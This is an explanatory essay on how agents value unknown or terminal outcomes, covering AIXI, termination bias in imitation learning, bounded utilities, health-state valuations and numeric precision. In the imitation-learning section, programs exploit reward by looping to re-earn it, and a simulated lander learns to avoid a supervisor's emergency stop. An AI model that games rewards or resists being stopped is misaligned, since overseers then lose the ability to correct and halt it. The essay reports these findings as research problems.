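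Suppose an agent in the perilous environment is 99% sure that action 2 ends the interaction half the time, and gives the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that action 2 is harmless. It therefore prefers action 1, but something makes it take action 2 ten times, and it survives. Ten survivals have a probability of 1/1,024 if the danger is real and 1 if it isn't, so the odds that the danger is real fall from 99:1 to 99:1,024. The agent's estimate of the risk of taking action 2 at the next step falls from 49.5% to about 4.4%.

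The value an agent gives to death has much less influence after the agent has survived several times. At the start, any per-step reward for death below about 0.48 keeps the agent on the safe action. After ten survivals, the reward would have to be below about −15.

Theorem 11 of Martin and colleagues extends this to the long run. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the path it follows, whatever the true risk. The limit means little if the risk is the same at every step, say one half, because the agent is then certain to die eventually. But the estimate doesn't have to reach zero for its decline to matter, as the ten survivals show.

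The agent in this example applies Bayes' rule correctly, since survival is evidence of safety. But only its own death could favour the risky hypothesis over the safe twin, and it can't learn from that. Someone who watched 1,024 such agents take action 2 ten times each would see about one survivor on average and could estimate the risk correctly. A hospital that records what happens to its patients is in the same position as this observer.

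The result also applies only to risks that the agent takes. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." They describe an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so its experience is the same whether or not jumping is fatal, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

### The same zero in imitation learning

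AIXI is too idealised to build, but the implicit zero has also caused trouble in working programs. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. In the methods they examined, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and a formula converts D into the program's reward. When an episode ends, the rewards stop, so the state that follows is worth 0. This is harmless if a designer wrote the rewards with that zero in mind, but here the program learns its rewards, and their sign depends on which formula the researchers chose.

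One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the program gains by keeping the episode going. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A program could go back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The step back earns about 0, because the expert never takes it, but the program can then earn the first step's reward again. With their rewards of about 0.30 for the first step and 0.48 for the last, and a discount of 0.99 per step, the detour earns about 1.06 and the expert's route 0.77. The other common formula, log D, is never positive, so it encourages the program to end the episode as soon as possible.

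In experiments by Kostrikov and colleagues, the zero could make a program look better or worse than it was. One task used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls into a bad position. They fixed D at 0.5 for every action, so the robot earned the same positive reward at each step and learned nothing from the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than a program that copied the expert's actions directly. On tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, because finishing the task would have ended the rewards.

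They fixed this by letting the program learn a reward for the state after the end, as it does for any other state. The discriminator's output can then depend on whether the expert's episodes end in the same way. With this change, the program quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) named the two tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias*, and tested the remedy on tasks that can end in more than one way. The first two tasks in the table end only when the program succeeds or time runs out. The other three also end if the program opens the wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order, or touches lava.

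| Reward | Reach goal | Fetch key, reach goal | Open red door of four | Open red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, constant | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Negative, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned reward for the end | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Positive or negative, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

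The figures are success rates. A program with a constant negative reward, which learned nothing from the expert, always reached the goal in the simplest task because that was the only way to stop the penalties. The method that learned a reward for the end of an episode did less well when episodes could end in several ways. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the method using one terminal state for every ending, so that opening the red door and opening a wrong one are followed by the same reward. Vierø found the same difficulty with giving all unknown outcomes a single value.

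The comparison is limited because Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the 2018 method, with a different learning algorithm, and trained each program only three times. They also didn't test their preferred formula, log D − log(1 − D), on tasks where the program simply has to survive. Kostrikov and colleagues had already reported that this formula can fail on such tasks if the end is worth 0. The formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the program's actions, so most rewards are negative and the program learns to stop early.

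*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such programs, includes two that test for this mistake because many implementations still gave terminal states a value of 0. The two tasks are identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. A program that tends to stop early does well on the second and badly on the first, so a good score on only one suggests bias rather than skill.

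In *LS-IQ* (2023), Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues found that IQ-Learn, a leading method from 2021, also gave the end of an episode a value of zero. They replaced the zero with the value of receiving a fixed reward r for ever, r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount per step. With a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.99, an ending is worth −100 instead of 0. In a simple test, a moving point had to reach a target without entering an area that ended the episode. IQ-Learn reached the target consistently only with the corrected value. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar formula and found it much less stable than learning the value step by step. Al-Hafez and colleagues could use theirs because their method fixes the rewards in advance. *RAPID* (2025) applied LS-IQ, including its treatment of terminal states, to drones that navigate by camera.

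Giving an ending a value of zero can also distort learning when every reward is zero. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander that a supervisor could halt with an emergency stop. They started from an existing policy and set the reward for being stopped to 0, so the policy should have stayed much the same. But their method also scored the lander for staying close to the existing policy, and the end of an episode cut off all later scores. The lander learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed.

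Pronovost and colleagues corrected this by giving a stop the estimated value of what would have followed without it. This suits an emergency stop, because the supervisor has interrupted a flight that could have continued, but it would not suit a crash, after which the flight cannot continue.

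## What does a bound on utility do to the weight of the unknown?

If an agent's utilities have no lower limit, she can give an unknown outcome, however improbable, a value so low that it outweighs everything she knows about an act. With both a lower and an upper limit, she can calculate how much the unknown could matter, even though she can't describe it.

### The most an unknown outcome can change

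Let m be the floor and M the ceiling. Suppose an act leads to something unknown with probability q, and let K be the part of its expected utility that comes from known outcomes. The act's expected utility is then K + q · u(x). Since u(x) lies between m and M,

K + qm ≤ EU ≤ K + qM.

These limits are q(M − m) apart, so no change of mind about u(x) can move the act's expected utility by more than that. Act 1 is better than act 2, whatever their unknown outcomes turn out to be, if the worst case for act 1 beats the best case for act 2:

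K₁ + q₁m > K₂ + q₂M.

This test allows the two acts to have different unknown outcomes, as Vierø's theory does. It is stricter than necessary for an agent who gives both outcomes the same value, u(x). For her, the difference between the acts is K₁ − K₂ + (q₁ − q₂)u(x). This is linear in u(x), so she only has to check that it is positive when u(x) is m and when it is M.

In the original two-drug example, the new drug has K = 0.80 and q = 0.05, and the old drug is worth 0.70 and has no unknown effects. The last column of the table varies q but keeps the ratio of successes to failures among the other patients fixed.

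| Floor (ceiling 1) | New drug's expected utility at q = 0.05 | New drug wins whatever u(x) is if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 17% |
| −1 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 7.7% |
| −10 | 0.30 to 0.85 | 1.3% |
| −100 | −4.20 to 0.85 | 0.14% |

With q at 0.05, any floor above −2 makes the new drug the better choice. With a floor of −10, the doctor again needs a value for u(x) to choose, because 0.70 lies between 0.30 and 0.85.

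Suppose the old drug also has a 0.05 chance of an unknown effect. The known part of its expected utility falls to 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so the new drug leads by 0.135 on the known outcomes. The new drug's unknown effect could be worse than the old drug's by as much as M − m, the length of the utility scale, so the new drug is certain to have the higher expected utility only if M − m is less than 0.135/0.05 = 2.7.

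Rescaling does not make the unknown less important. If an agent converts a −10 to 1 scale into a 0 to 1 scale, success stays at 1 and failure moves from 0 to about 0.91. The unknown effect can still move the new drug's expected utility by 0.05, which is more than half the gap between failure and success.

The same limit protects an agent from Pascal's mugging, which the forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes. A stranger demands $5 and threatens to make an enormous number of people suffer unless he gets it. If losing $5 costs the agent c units of utility, she should refuse whenever she thinks paying would lower the chance of the suffering by less than c/(M − m). Without a bound, he could make paying worthwhile at any given level of doubt by threatening more people.

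### Four arguments for a bound

In the St. Petersburg game, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and pays 2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible n adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected payout, so the total is infinite and a player should give up any finite sum to play. If the prizes are money, one can reply that casinos have limited funds or that extra money matters less to the rich, but neither reply works if the prizes are amounts of utility. The argument then requires outcomes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on without end, with probabilities that shrink no faster than their utilities grow. If utility is capped at 1,024, the expected utility of the game is only 11.

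In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee published a more elaborate argument, a Dutch book against an agent with unbounded utilities whose probabilities obey all the usual laws. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the bets, which also depend on when a fair coin first lands tails. The first four of the infinitely many bets are below.

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected gain |
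|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if toss 1 is heads | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 |
| 2 | 4 if it first comes on toss 1 | 12 if on toss 2 | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| 3 | 12 if on toss 2 | 32 if on toss 3 | −3 + 4 = 1 |
| 4 | 32 if on toss 3 | 80 if on toss 4 | −4 + 5 = 1 |

Every bet looks worth taking, but an agent who takes them all is certain to lose 1. If tails first comes on toss 3, for example, she loses 1 on the first bet, wins 32 on the third and loses 32 on the fourth. This certain loss requires stakes that grow without limit. If no bet can pay more than 100, the series stops after bet 4. She then loses 1 with probability 15/16 and gains 79 with probability 1/16, for an average gain of 4. Lopez-Wild explains that the expected value of infinitely many bets can differ from the limit that the finite totals approach. The two are equal if the running total always stays within fixed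 bounds, as it must for an agent with bounded utilities.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, answer McGee without bounding utility. They imagine that Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She may eat any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. Whatever else she takes, one more piece makes her better off, yet taking every piece is a disaster. So even if each piece is worth taking, it doesn't follow that she should take them all. An agent who faces McGee's bets all at once should compare whole sets of bets and choose some large finite set, though there is no best one. If she has to decide bet by bet and can't commit herself in advance, she may lose, but Arntzenius and colleagues blame her inability to bind herself, not her utilities. Their reply is persuasive partly because Eve's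 problem involves only one apple and would remain if her utilities were bounded.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers agents like AIXI, which take every computable environment seriously. He makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives every such environment a positive probability, and an algorithm can calculate a positive lower limit for that probability from the environment's description.
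- Her utility depends on the sequence of things she perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption.
- An algorithm can calculate guaranteed minimum utilities from the beginnings of some of these sequences, and there is no limit to how high these minimums go.

The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined, because short programs can produce enormous numbers. The largest number that programs up to a given length can produce repeatedly exceeds any computable function of that length. Some simple environments therefore have a utility so large that multiplying it by their probability still gives at least 1. There are infinitely many such environments, so the sum does not converge. If utility is unbounded below in the same way as above, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Unlike the St. Petersburg game, which an agent can decline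 to play, this problem arises whatever the agent does.

The fourth argument comes from the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954, which derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) reports that Fishburn and Savage later discovered that these axioms imply a bounded utility function, which Savage had not foreseen. The axioms require the agent to rank all acts, where an act is any possible way of assigning outcomes to states. If her utilities were unbounded, one of these acts would resemble the St. Petersburg game. Improving one of its prizes should make the act better, but its expected utility would be infinite both before and after.

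Wakker mainly blames the requirement that an agent rank all acts. He relaxes it, keeps Savage's other postulates, and obtains a theory that permits unbounded utilities as long as each act the agent ranks has a finite expected utility. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) had already given axioms for expected utility that do not force a bound. So Savage's result supports a bound only for someone who thinks a rational agent must be able to compare every act that can be defined, including acts nobody could perform.

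All four arguments are about whether a bound exists, not where it is. Floors of −1 and −1,000,000 satisfy them equally well, but only the first settles the choice between the two drugs.

### When something falls below the floor

An agent may later find that the floor she chose was too high. Suppose her scale runs from −1 to 1, and doctors discover an effect so bad that she would prefer certain failure to a gamble between success and that effect unless the chance of success were at least 80%. By Karni and Vierø's method, the effect has a utility of −0.8/0.2 = −4.

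She could *truncate* the new value, recording it as −1 and leaving the rest of the scale alone. She would then calculate that she should take the gamble at any chance of success above 50%, which is not what she prefers. She would also count every effect below −1 as equally bad, so she would see no point in reducing one to a milder one that is still below −1.

She could instead lower the floor to −4. If her utilities must still fit between −1 and 1, she can multiply every value by 0.4 and add 0.6. Success stays at 1, failure moves to 0.6, the old floor to 0.2 and the new effect to −1. This is a positive affine transformation, so her choices among the old outcomes don't change, as Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences requires. If she lowers the floor and rescales often, the utilities of the familiar outcomes will get closer together, which causes problems when utilities are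 stored in finitely many bits.

The default value keeps its meaning only if she converts it too. Suppose she had valued the new drug's unknown effect at −1 and taken the drug. If she leaves the −1 unchanged, it is now equivalent to −4 on the original scale. The drug is then worth only 0.60 on that scale, and she refuses it.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why she chose −1. If it was an estimate based on past surprises, she should convert it to 0.2 like any other value. If she was following a policy of assuming the worst, it should move down with the floor, and a discovery about an unrelated medicine will have made her refuse this one. In either case, the unknown can matter more on the longer scale, because a floor of −4 no longer guarantees that the new drug is better, as a floor of −1 did.

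### States worse than death

Health economists ran into this problem when measuring how people value states of health. They count benefits in *quality-adjusted life years*, multiplying the time a person spends in a state by the value of that state, with full health at 1 and death at 0. Many people say that some states are worse than death, so the scale extends below 0.

The EQ-5D questionnaire describes health by five characteristics, such as pain and mobility, each with three levels, which gives 243 states. A British survey asked members of the public to value 45 of them, and Dolan, in *Modelling valuations for health states*, developed a way to estimate the others. For a state better than death, respondents say how many years in full health, x, are as good as ten years in the state, and its value is x/10. For a state worse than death, they compare dying at once with 10 − x years in the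 state followed by x years in full health. If x makes the two equally good, the state's value is −x/(10 − x).

This formula has no natural minimum. Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, explain that the lowest value in the British study was −39 because the interviewers used steps of three months. Someone who would accept three months in the state only if 9.75 healthy years followed gives it a value of −9.75/0.25 = −39. With steps of a year the minimum would have been −9, and with steps of a month −119. If someone would not accept any time in the state, the formula gives a value of minus infinity.

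Researchers therefore transform the negative values to fit between −1 and 0. The British study used a *monotonic* transformation, which replaces v with v/(1 − v). This is equivalent to dividing x by 10 instead of by 10 − x, so −39 becomes −0.975, the minimum that *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* also reports. A linear transformation divides all negative values by the same number, which must be 39 for −39 to become −1.

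| Healthy years needed (x) | Raw value | Monotonic | Linear | Truncated at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.006 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.026 | −1 |
| 8 | −4 | −0.80 | −0.103 | −1 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 | −1 |

The choice between these methods can change which treatments seem worth their cost. A treatment that moves a patient from a state valued at −4 to one valued at −1 for a year gains 3 quality-adjusted life years on the raw scale, 0.3 after the monotonic transformation, and none after truncation.

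The raw values also have a large effect on averages. Suppose nine people value a state at 0.5 and one values it at −39. The raw average is −3.45, far worse than death, although nine of the ten people consider the state better than death. After the monotonic transformation, the average is about 0.35. In the set of British values that *An empirical evaluation of the SF-12, SF-6D, EQ-5D and Michigan Hand Outcome Questionnaire* uses, the worst state has a value of −0.59. American data are just as sensitive to the method. *Revisiting United States valuation of EQ-5D states* (2011) compares three ways of estimating values from them, which put 203, 42 and 3 of the 243 states below death.

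The monotonic and linear methods change only the negative values, so unlike an affine transformation of the whole scale, they change how bad states compare with good ones. Tilling and colleagues report an objection by Patrick and others that the transformed numbers are no longer utilities on the same scale as the positive ones. They also see no obvious reason to stop at −1, since a year of extreme pain might do as much harm as two healthy years do good. Richardson and Hawthorne argue for a floor of −0.25 because they believe nobody can experience a state as bad as −1.

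In newer surveys, the question itself sets the lowest possible value. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes a method in which respondents value states better than death in the usual way. For worse states, they compare ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state with a shorter time in full health. If t healthy years are equally good, the value is (t − 10)/10. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* applies this method. A respondent who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the state gives it −1 and cannot report anything lower. Researchers no longer have to transform extreme answers, but they also can't tell how many people would have given one. In *Population preference values for health states in relapsed or refractory B-precursor acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, a British study that kept the older formula, researchers replaced every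 value below −1 with −1.

These floors would matter to a doctor choosing between the two drugs if success meant full health and failure meant death. With a floor of −1, the new drug would be better whatever its unknown effect. With a floor of −39, its expected utility could be as low as −1.15, so she would need to estimate u(x).

### How much value is there already?

A bound causes a different problem for an agent who cares about a total, such as the number of happy lives in all of history. If her utility levels off as the total grows, the benefit of another happy life depends on how many there have been. She might therefore have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* calls this the *Egyptology objection* and cites a 2020 discussion of it by Wilkinson.

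For example, suppose that a total of V million happy lives has utility V/(V + 100). The agent can add 10 million lives for certain or take a one in eight chance of adding 100 million. If there have been no other happy lives, the sure option gains 0.091 and the gamble 0.0625 in expectation, so she takes the sure option. If there have already been 900 million, the sure option gains 0.00099 and the gamble 0.00114, so she gambles. Her choice depends on how many happy lives there have already been, even though she can't affect that number.

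She could avoid this by using a different curve. If the utility of V is 1 − e^(−V/100), a past total of B million lives multiplies the gain from every option by the same factor, e^(−B/100), so the sure option remains better whatever happened in Egypt. But this curve has a ceiling and no floor. If miserable lives count against happy ones, the total can be negative, and utility then falls without limit. If the total can take any value, positive or negative, no increasing curve with both a floor and a ceiling can make past totals irrelevant to every choice.

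Another reply applies the bound to the difference the agent's act makes instead of to the total. The past then no longer affects the calculation. However, two people who both want more happy lives may disagree about the value of the same result because one of them brought it about. If larger gains count for proportionately less, the agent can also make a gain count for more by dividing it among several acts.

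The bound may also be so distant that the utility curve is almost straight over any total she is likely to meet. Egypt then makes almost no difference, but the bound no longer limits the weight of the unknown much. If the utility of V million lives is V/(V + 10¹²), an unknown outcome with a one in a million chance of reaching the ceiling is worth as much as about a trillion certain lives. Another commenter on the post sees a dilemma, because a bound within practical reach makes the agent insensitive to large differences in scale, while a very distant one has practically no effect.

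The objection doesn't affect the doctor's choice between the two drugs, because her scale measures what happens to one patient.

### Doing without a bound

Arntzenius and colleagues doubt that a rational agent must have bounded utilities. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function can represent them.

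An agent with unbounded utility can still have finite expected utilities if large outcomes are improbable enough. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives the example of someone who values each planet in the universe at 1 and thinks that the universe has exactly n planets with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Her utility has no upper bound, but its expected value is only 2. A reply to the comment objects that such probabilities require a strange prejudice against large things. De Blanc's theorem also rules them out for an agent who meets his assumptions.

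The same method can assign a value to the new drug's unknown effect when utility has no floor. If the effect has utility −n with probability 2⁻ⁿ for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, then u(x) is −2, the value at which the two drugs tie. But if its utility is −2ⁿ instead, u(x) is −∞, and the agent must refuse the drug however unlikely an unknown effect is. The two assumptions differ mainly in how bad the rarest effects are, and nobody has evidence about that. With a floor of −10, u(x) is about −2 under the first assumption and −4.25 under the second. The agent still has to choose between the assumptions, but a guess about the rarest effects can no longer outweigh everything else.

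She might instead ignore very small probabilities. A commenter suggests that someone can value a certainty of saving a billion lives a thousand times as much as a certainty of saving a million, and still give almost no weight to a one in a million chance of saving the billion. This blocks Pascal's mugging without a bound on utility, but the result depends on how she divides up the outcomes. Suppose she ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.001. The new drug's unknown effect has a probability of 0.05, so she counts it. If she divides it into a hundred equally likely kinds of effect, each has a probability of 0.0005, and she ignores them all.

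## How much precision is lost when utilities are stored in finitely many bits?

An agent who repeatedly lowers her floor and rescales her utilities to fit between −1 and 1 needs more and more decimal places to tell the familiar outcomes apart. Any physical agent, including a computer, has finite memory, so it eventually has to round.

Suppose the agent stores each utility in b bits, which gives her 2ᵇ codes. If she spaces them evenly from the floor m to the ceiling M, with one at each end, there are 2ᵇ − 1 gaps between neighbouring codes, each of width

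Δ = (M − m)/(2ᵇ − 1).

The *quantisation step*, Δ, is the gap between adjacent values that can be stored. Rounding each utility to the nearest such value changes it by at most Δ/2. An act's expected utility is a weighted average of utilities, so it also changes by at most Δ/2. In the worst case, rounding lowers the better act's expected utility by Δ/2 and raises the other's by Δ/2, so it is certain to preserve the choice between them only if the true gap in expected utility is greater than Δ.

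Keeping the same step on a scale k times as long takes about log₂ k more bits. With a ceiling of 1, lowering the floor from −1 to −1,000,000 takes only about 19 more bits per outcome. But an agent with a fixed number of bits can run out of precision. The earlier agent who found an effect worth −4 multiplied every utility by 0.4 and added 0.6, which loses about 1.3 bits of precision. If she stores each utility in 8 bits and does this six times, starting each time from the rounded values, success and failure end up with the same code.

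### Three bits and two drugs

In the original two-drug example, let the scale run from −10 to 1 and let u(x) be −2.5, slightly below the break-even value of −2, so the old drug is better. Three bits give the agent eight values, spaced 11/7 (about 1.571) apart, and the three highest are −2.143, −0.571 and 1.

| | True value | Value with three bits |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.571 |
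| Unconsidered effect x | −2.5 | −2.143 |
| Expected utility of the old drug | 0.70 | 0.529 |
| Expected utility of the new drug | 0.675 | 0.607 |

Rounding makes her choose the new drug, mainly because of the error in the value of failure. That error lowers the old drug's expected utility by 0.171, but lowers the new drug's by only 0.086 because it fails half as often. Even if she stored x exactly, the new drug would still have the higher expected utility, 0.589 to 0.529. She has used five of her eight codes for values below −2.5, where she knows of no outcome. If her floor were −2.5, the step would be 0.5 and three bits would store all three utilities exactly. So a floor low enough to leave room for terrible unknown outcomes can make her misjudge familiar ones.

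By the general rule, she needs nine bits to guarantee the right choice, because the step must be below 0.025. Seven are enough here because the drugs have most of their probabilities in common. Each succeeds at least 70% of the time and fails at least 15% of the time, and rounding errors on that shared 85% affect both drugs equally. The drugs differ only in the remaining 15%, so rounding can change the gap between their expected utilities by at most 0.15Δ.

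With fewer bits, the result depends on where the codes fall. Four bits give the right choice, and so do two, although with two bits success and failure share a code. With one bit, all three outcomes have a utility of 1, so the drugs tie.

### Why the position of zero matters

Most programs use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, like scientific notation. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore grow with the size of the numbers. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, the gap is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ just above 1 and about 10⁻¹⁰ near a million. The gaps are smallest near zero, so the choice of which outcome has a utility of zero affects precision, even though in theory that choice is arbitrary.

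Suppose an agent gives a loss of size L the utility −(1 − e^(−L)), which is 0 for no loss and approaches −1 as L grows. The utilities of large losses are just above −1, where neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2⁻⁵³ apart. Once e^(−L) falls below half that gap, at L = 54 ln 2 (about 37.4), the computer rounds the utility to exactly −1. All larger losses then have the same utility, so the agent has no reason to stop such a loss from growing.

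Adding 1 to every utility gives e^(−L), which puts the floor at zero. In theory this changes no choice, but on a computer it moves the utilities crowded near the floor to where floating-point numbers are most closely spaced.

| Format | Losses tie above this L with −(1 − e^(−L)) | Losses tie above this L with e^(−L) |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision, 64 bits | 37.4 | 745 |
| Single precision, 32 bits | 17.3 | 104 |
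| bfloat16, 16 bits, common in machine learning | 6.2 | 93 |

The disadvantage is that tiny losses now give values very close together, just below 1. In double precision, a loss of 10⁻¹⁷ gives the same stored value as no loss, whereas a carefully written program could distinguish them with the first formula.

A small term can also vanish when a program adds it to a large one. Suppose an agent who values the total number of happy lives includes a trillion past lives in every sum. Near a trillion, double-precision numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of adding one life leaves the total unchanged. She can avoid this by leaving out whatever all her options share.

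Some programs also contain thresholds that erase differences the number format would preserve. NegMAS, a Python library for automated negotiation, has a function that rescales utilities to run from 0 to 1. If the best and worst utilities differ by less than 10⁻⁸, it gives every outcome the same utility. A similar threshold may explain a problem in *Rewards Precision* (2015), a discussion among users of PRISM, software for calculating probabilities and expected rewards in models of random systems. A user solved the problem by multiplying all the rewards by a constant, as Gethin Norman had suggested. Multiplication hardly changes the relative precision of floating-point numbers, so the cause was probably a limit on absolute size somewhere else.

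A program can avoid rounding its inputs by using as many digits as they need. Gambit, a game theory program, accepts payoffs as fractions or as decimals with any number of places, according to its *General concepts*. An agent who stores utilities this way has no fixed quantisation step, but also no fixed limit on the memory she needs.

### Minus infinity as a default

Floating-point formats also have a code for minus infinity, and some software uses it as a default value. NegMAS's *MappingUtilityFunction* returns −∞ for any outcome that the user's formula can't evaluate, such as a contract that gives a price but does not mention delivery. (A remark in the NegMAS documentation gives the default as 0.0, but the example there returns −∞.) The user can choose a finite value instead, such as the −1,000 used in one example. By default, NegMAS also values a failure to reach agreement at −∞, so any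 deal with a finite value is better than none.

A default utility of −∞ is reasonable for an offer that an agent can avoid making, but not for an outcome x that might happen by chance. Any act with a positive probability of x then has an expected utility of −∞, because no finite gain can compensate. If every act has some chance of x, all acts tie, and a drug with a one in a billion chance of an unknown effect is no better than one with a 99% chance.

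Karni and Vierø's Archimedean axiom, A.2, rules out an infinitely bad x. The ties also violate independence, A.3, because the agent prefers success to failure but becomes indifferent when each is mixed with the same small chance of x.

An agent who thinks x is worse than any amount of failure can keep independence by comparing the probabilities of x first and using the other outcomes only to break ties. This rule violates A.2, but under it she still prefers the drug with the one in a billion chance. She must also refuse any new drug that is even slightly more likely than the old one to have an unknown effect.

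A utility of minus infinity causes trouble even when x is impossible. In floating-point arithmetic, 0 × (−∞) gives NaN ("not a number"), so a program that includes this product for the old drug, which has no chance of x, will get no usable expected utility. NegMAS also gets NaN when it compares two outcomes by subtracting one utility of −∞ from another, although its ranking function treats them as equal. Utilities with an infinite floor also can't be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because the calculation divides by the length of the scale, which is infinite.

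With a default of −1,000, the agent can still compare two risky drugs. She would refuse the new drug at its original 0.05 chance of x but accept it if the chance were below about 1 in 7,000.

Other programs use different defaults. In Gambit, according to its *User guide*, a point in a game with no outcome attached has a payoff of zero for every player. In the guide's example, a buyer loses 1 if she trusts a dishonest seller and gets 0 if she refuses to trade. If the modeler forgot to attach the outcome for dishonesty, she would also get 0 for being cheated, the same as for not trading. The guide still recommends stating the zero for not trading, to make the model easier to read.

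PRISM can calculate the expected reward that a system accumulates before it reaches a target. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* defines this reward as infinite if the probability of reaching the target is less than one. If the goal is to minimise the reward, every plan that might fail therefore ties for worst, whether it fails once in a million runs or every time. If the goal is to maximise it, any plan that might fail becomes infinitely valuable.

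### How learning programs store values

Reinforcement learning programs often keep their values within a fixed range because this makes learning more stable. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari games in 2013, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1. The same settings could then work for many games, but a reward of 10 points counted the same as one of 1,000.

A 2017 successor called C51 improved significantly on DQN's Atari results, according to *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022). For each action it learns a probability distribution over 51 fixed values for the total future reward. *Plasticine* (2025) gives their spacing as

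Δz = (V_max − V_min)/(N − 1),

which is the quantisation step with N = 51 points in place of 2ᵇ codes. On a scale from −10 to 10, the points are 0.4 apart.

When a value falls between two points, C51 divides the probability between them instead of rounding, giving more to the nearer point. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that this method preserves the expected value as long as all values lie within the range. With the eight points in the three-bit example, x becomes a 77% chance of −2.143 and a 23% chance of −3.714, which averages −2.5. Failure becomes a 64% chance of −0.571 and a 36% chance of 1, which averages 0. The drugs keep their true values of 0.70 and 0.675, so the old one ranks higher. This precision still takes memory, because the agent now has to store the percentages.

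The C51 code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) truncates values outside the range to V_min or V_max. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that users often have to adjust the range when the size of the rewards changes.

Several recent programs use a method called *HL-Gauss*, which replaces a target value with a narrow bell curve centred on it. The program learns to predict how much of the curve falls into each of a fixed set of bins, then recovers a single value by averaging the bin centres, weighted by these predictions. The designer chooses the number of bins and the lowest and highest values, as *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) explains.

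Designers choose the range and spacing of bins in different ways. *Seer* (2026), which trains small models for research tasks, uses 201 equal bins between −1 and 1, although its targets lie between 0 and 1. Using the same number of bins for only the target range would halve their width, adding one bit of precision. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) predicts the size of search trees, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, and places its bins at minus the powers of two. Twenty-one such bins cover −1 to about −1 million and, like floating-point numbers, are closest together near zero.

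*Start Classifying* (2026) measures how much the encoding matters when training a language model on mathematics problems. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a component called the critic predicts the result while the model is still working. The three binned methods below use 101 bins between −0.1 and 1.1. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five sets of competition problems.

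| How the critic represents its target | Average score |
|---|---|
| As a single number | 15.88 |
| In one bin | 14.86 |
| Divided between the two nearest bins | 17.55 |
| As a narrow bell curve over two or three bins | 18.74 |

Rounding can't explain these differences. The bins are about 0.012 wide, but two of them have centres within 0.001 of the targets 0 and 1, so even the one-bin method loses almost no precision. *Start Classifying* suggests instead that smoother targets make learning easier. Too much smoothing reduced the benefit, with a bell curve almost three times as wide lowering the score to 16.48. The HL-Gauss critic also predicted the model's chance of success more accurately than the one that used a single number.

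The scores come without margins of error, and there is reason to be cautious about them. Dividing a target between the two nearest bins puts about 92% of it in the same bin as the one-bin method, yet the two methods' scores differ by 2.69 points. The advantage of HL-Gauss over a single number is better supported, because it also appeared with a second language model and on tasks that involved searching for information.

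The range extends beyond 0 and 1 because, if it ended there, about half of each bell curve would fall outside it. The program would then squeeze the rest into almost a single bin, losing the smoothing. The system's floor is therefore slightly below the worst possible result for a technical reason, not because anyone expects a worse one.

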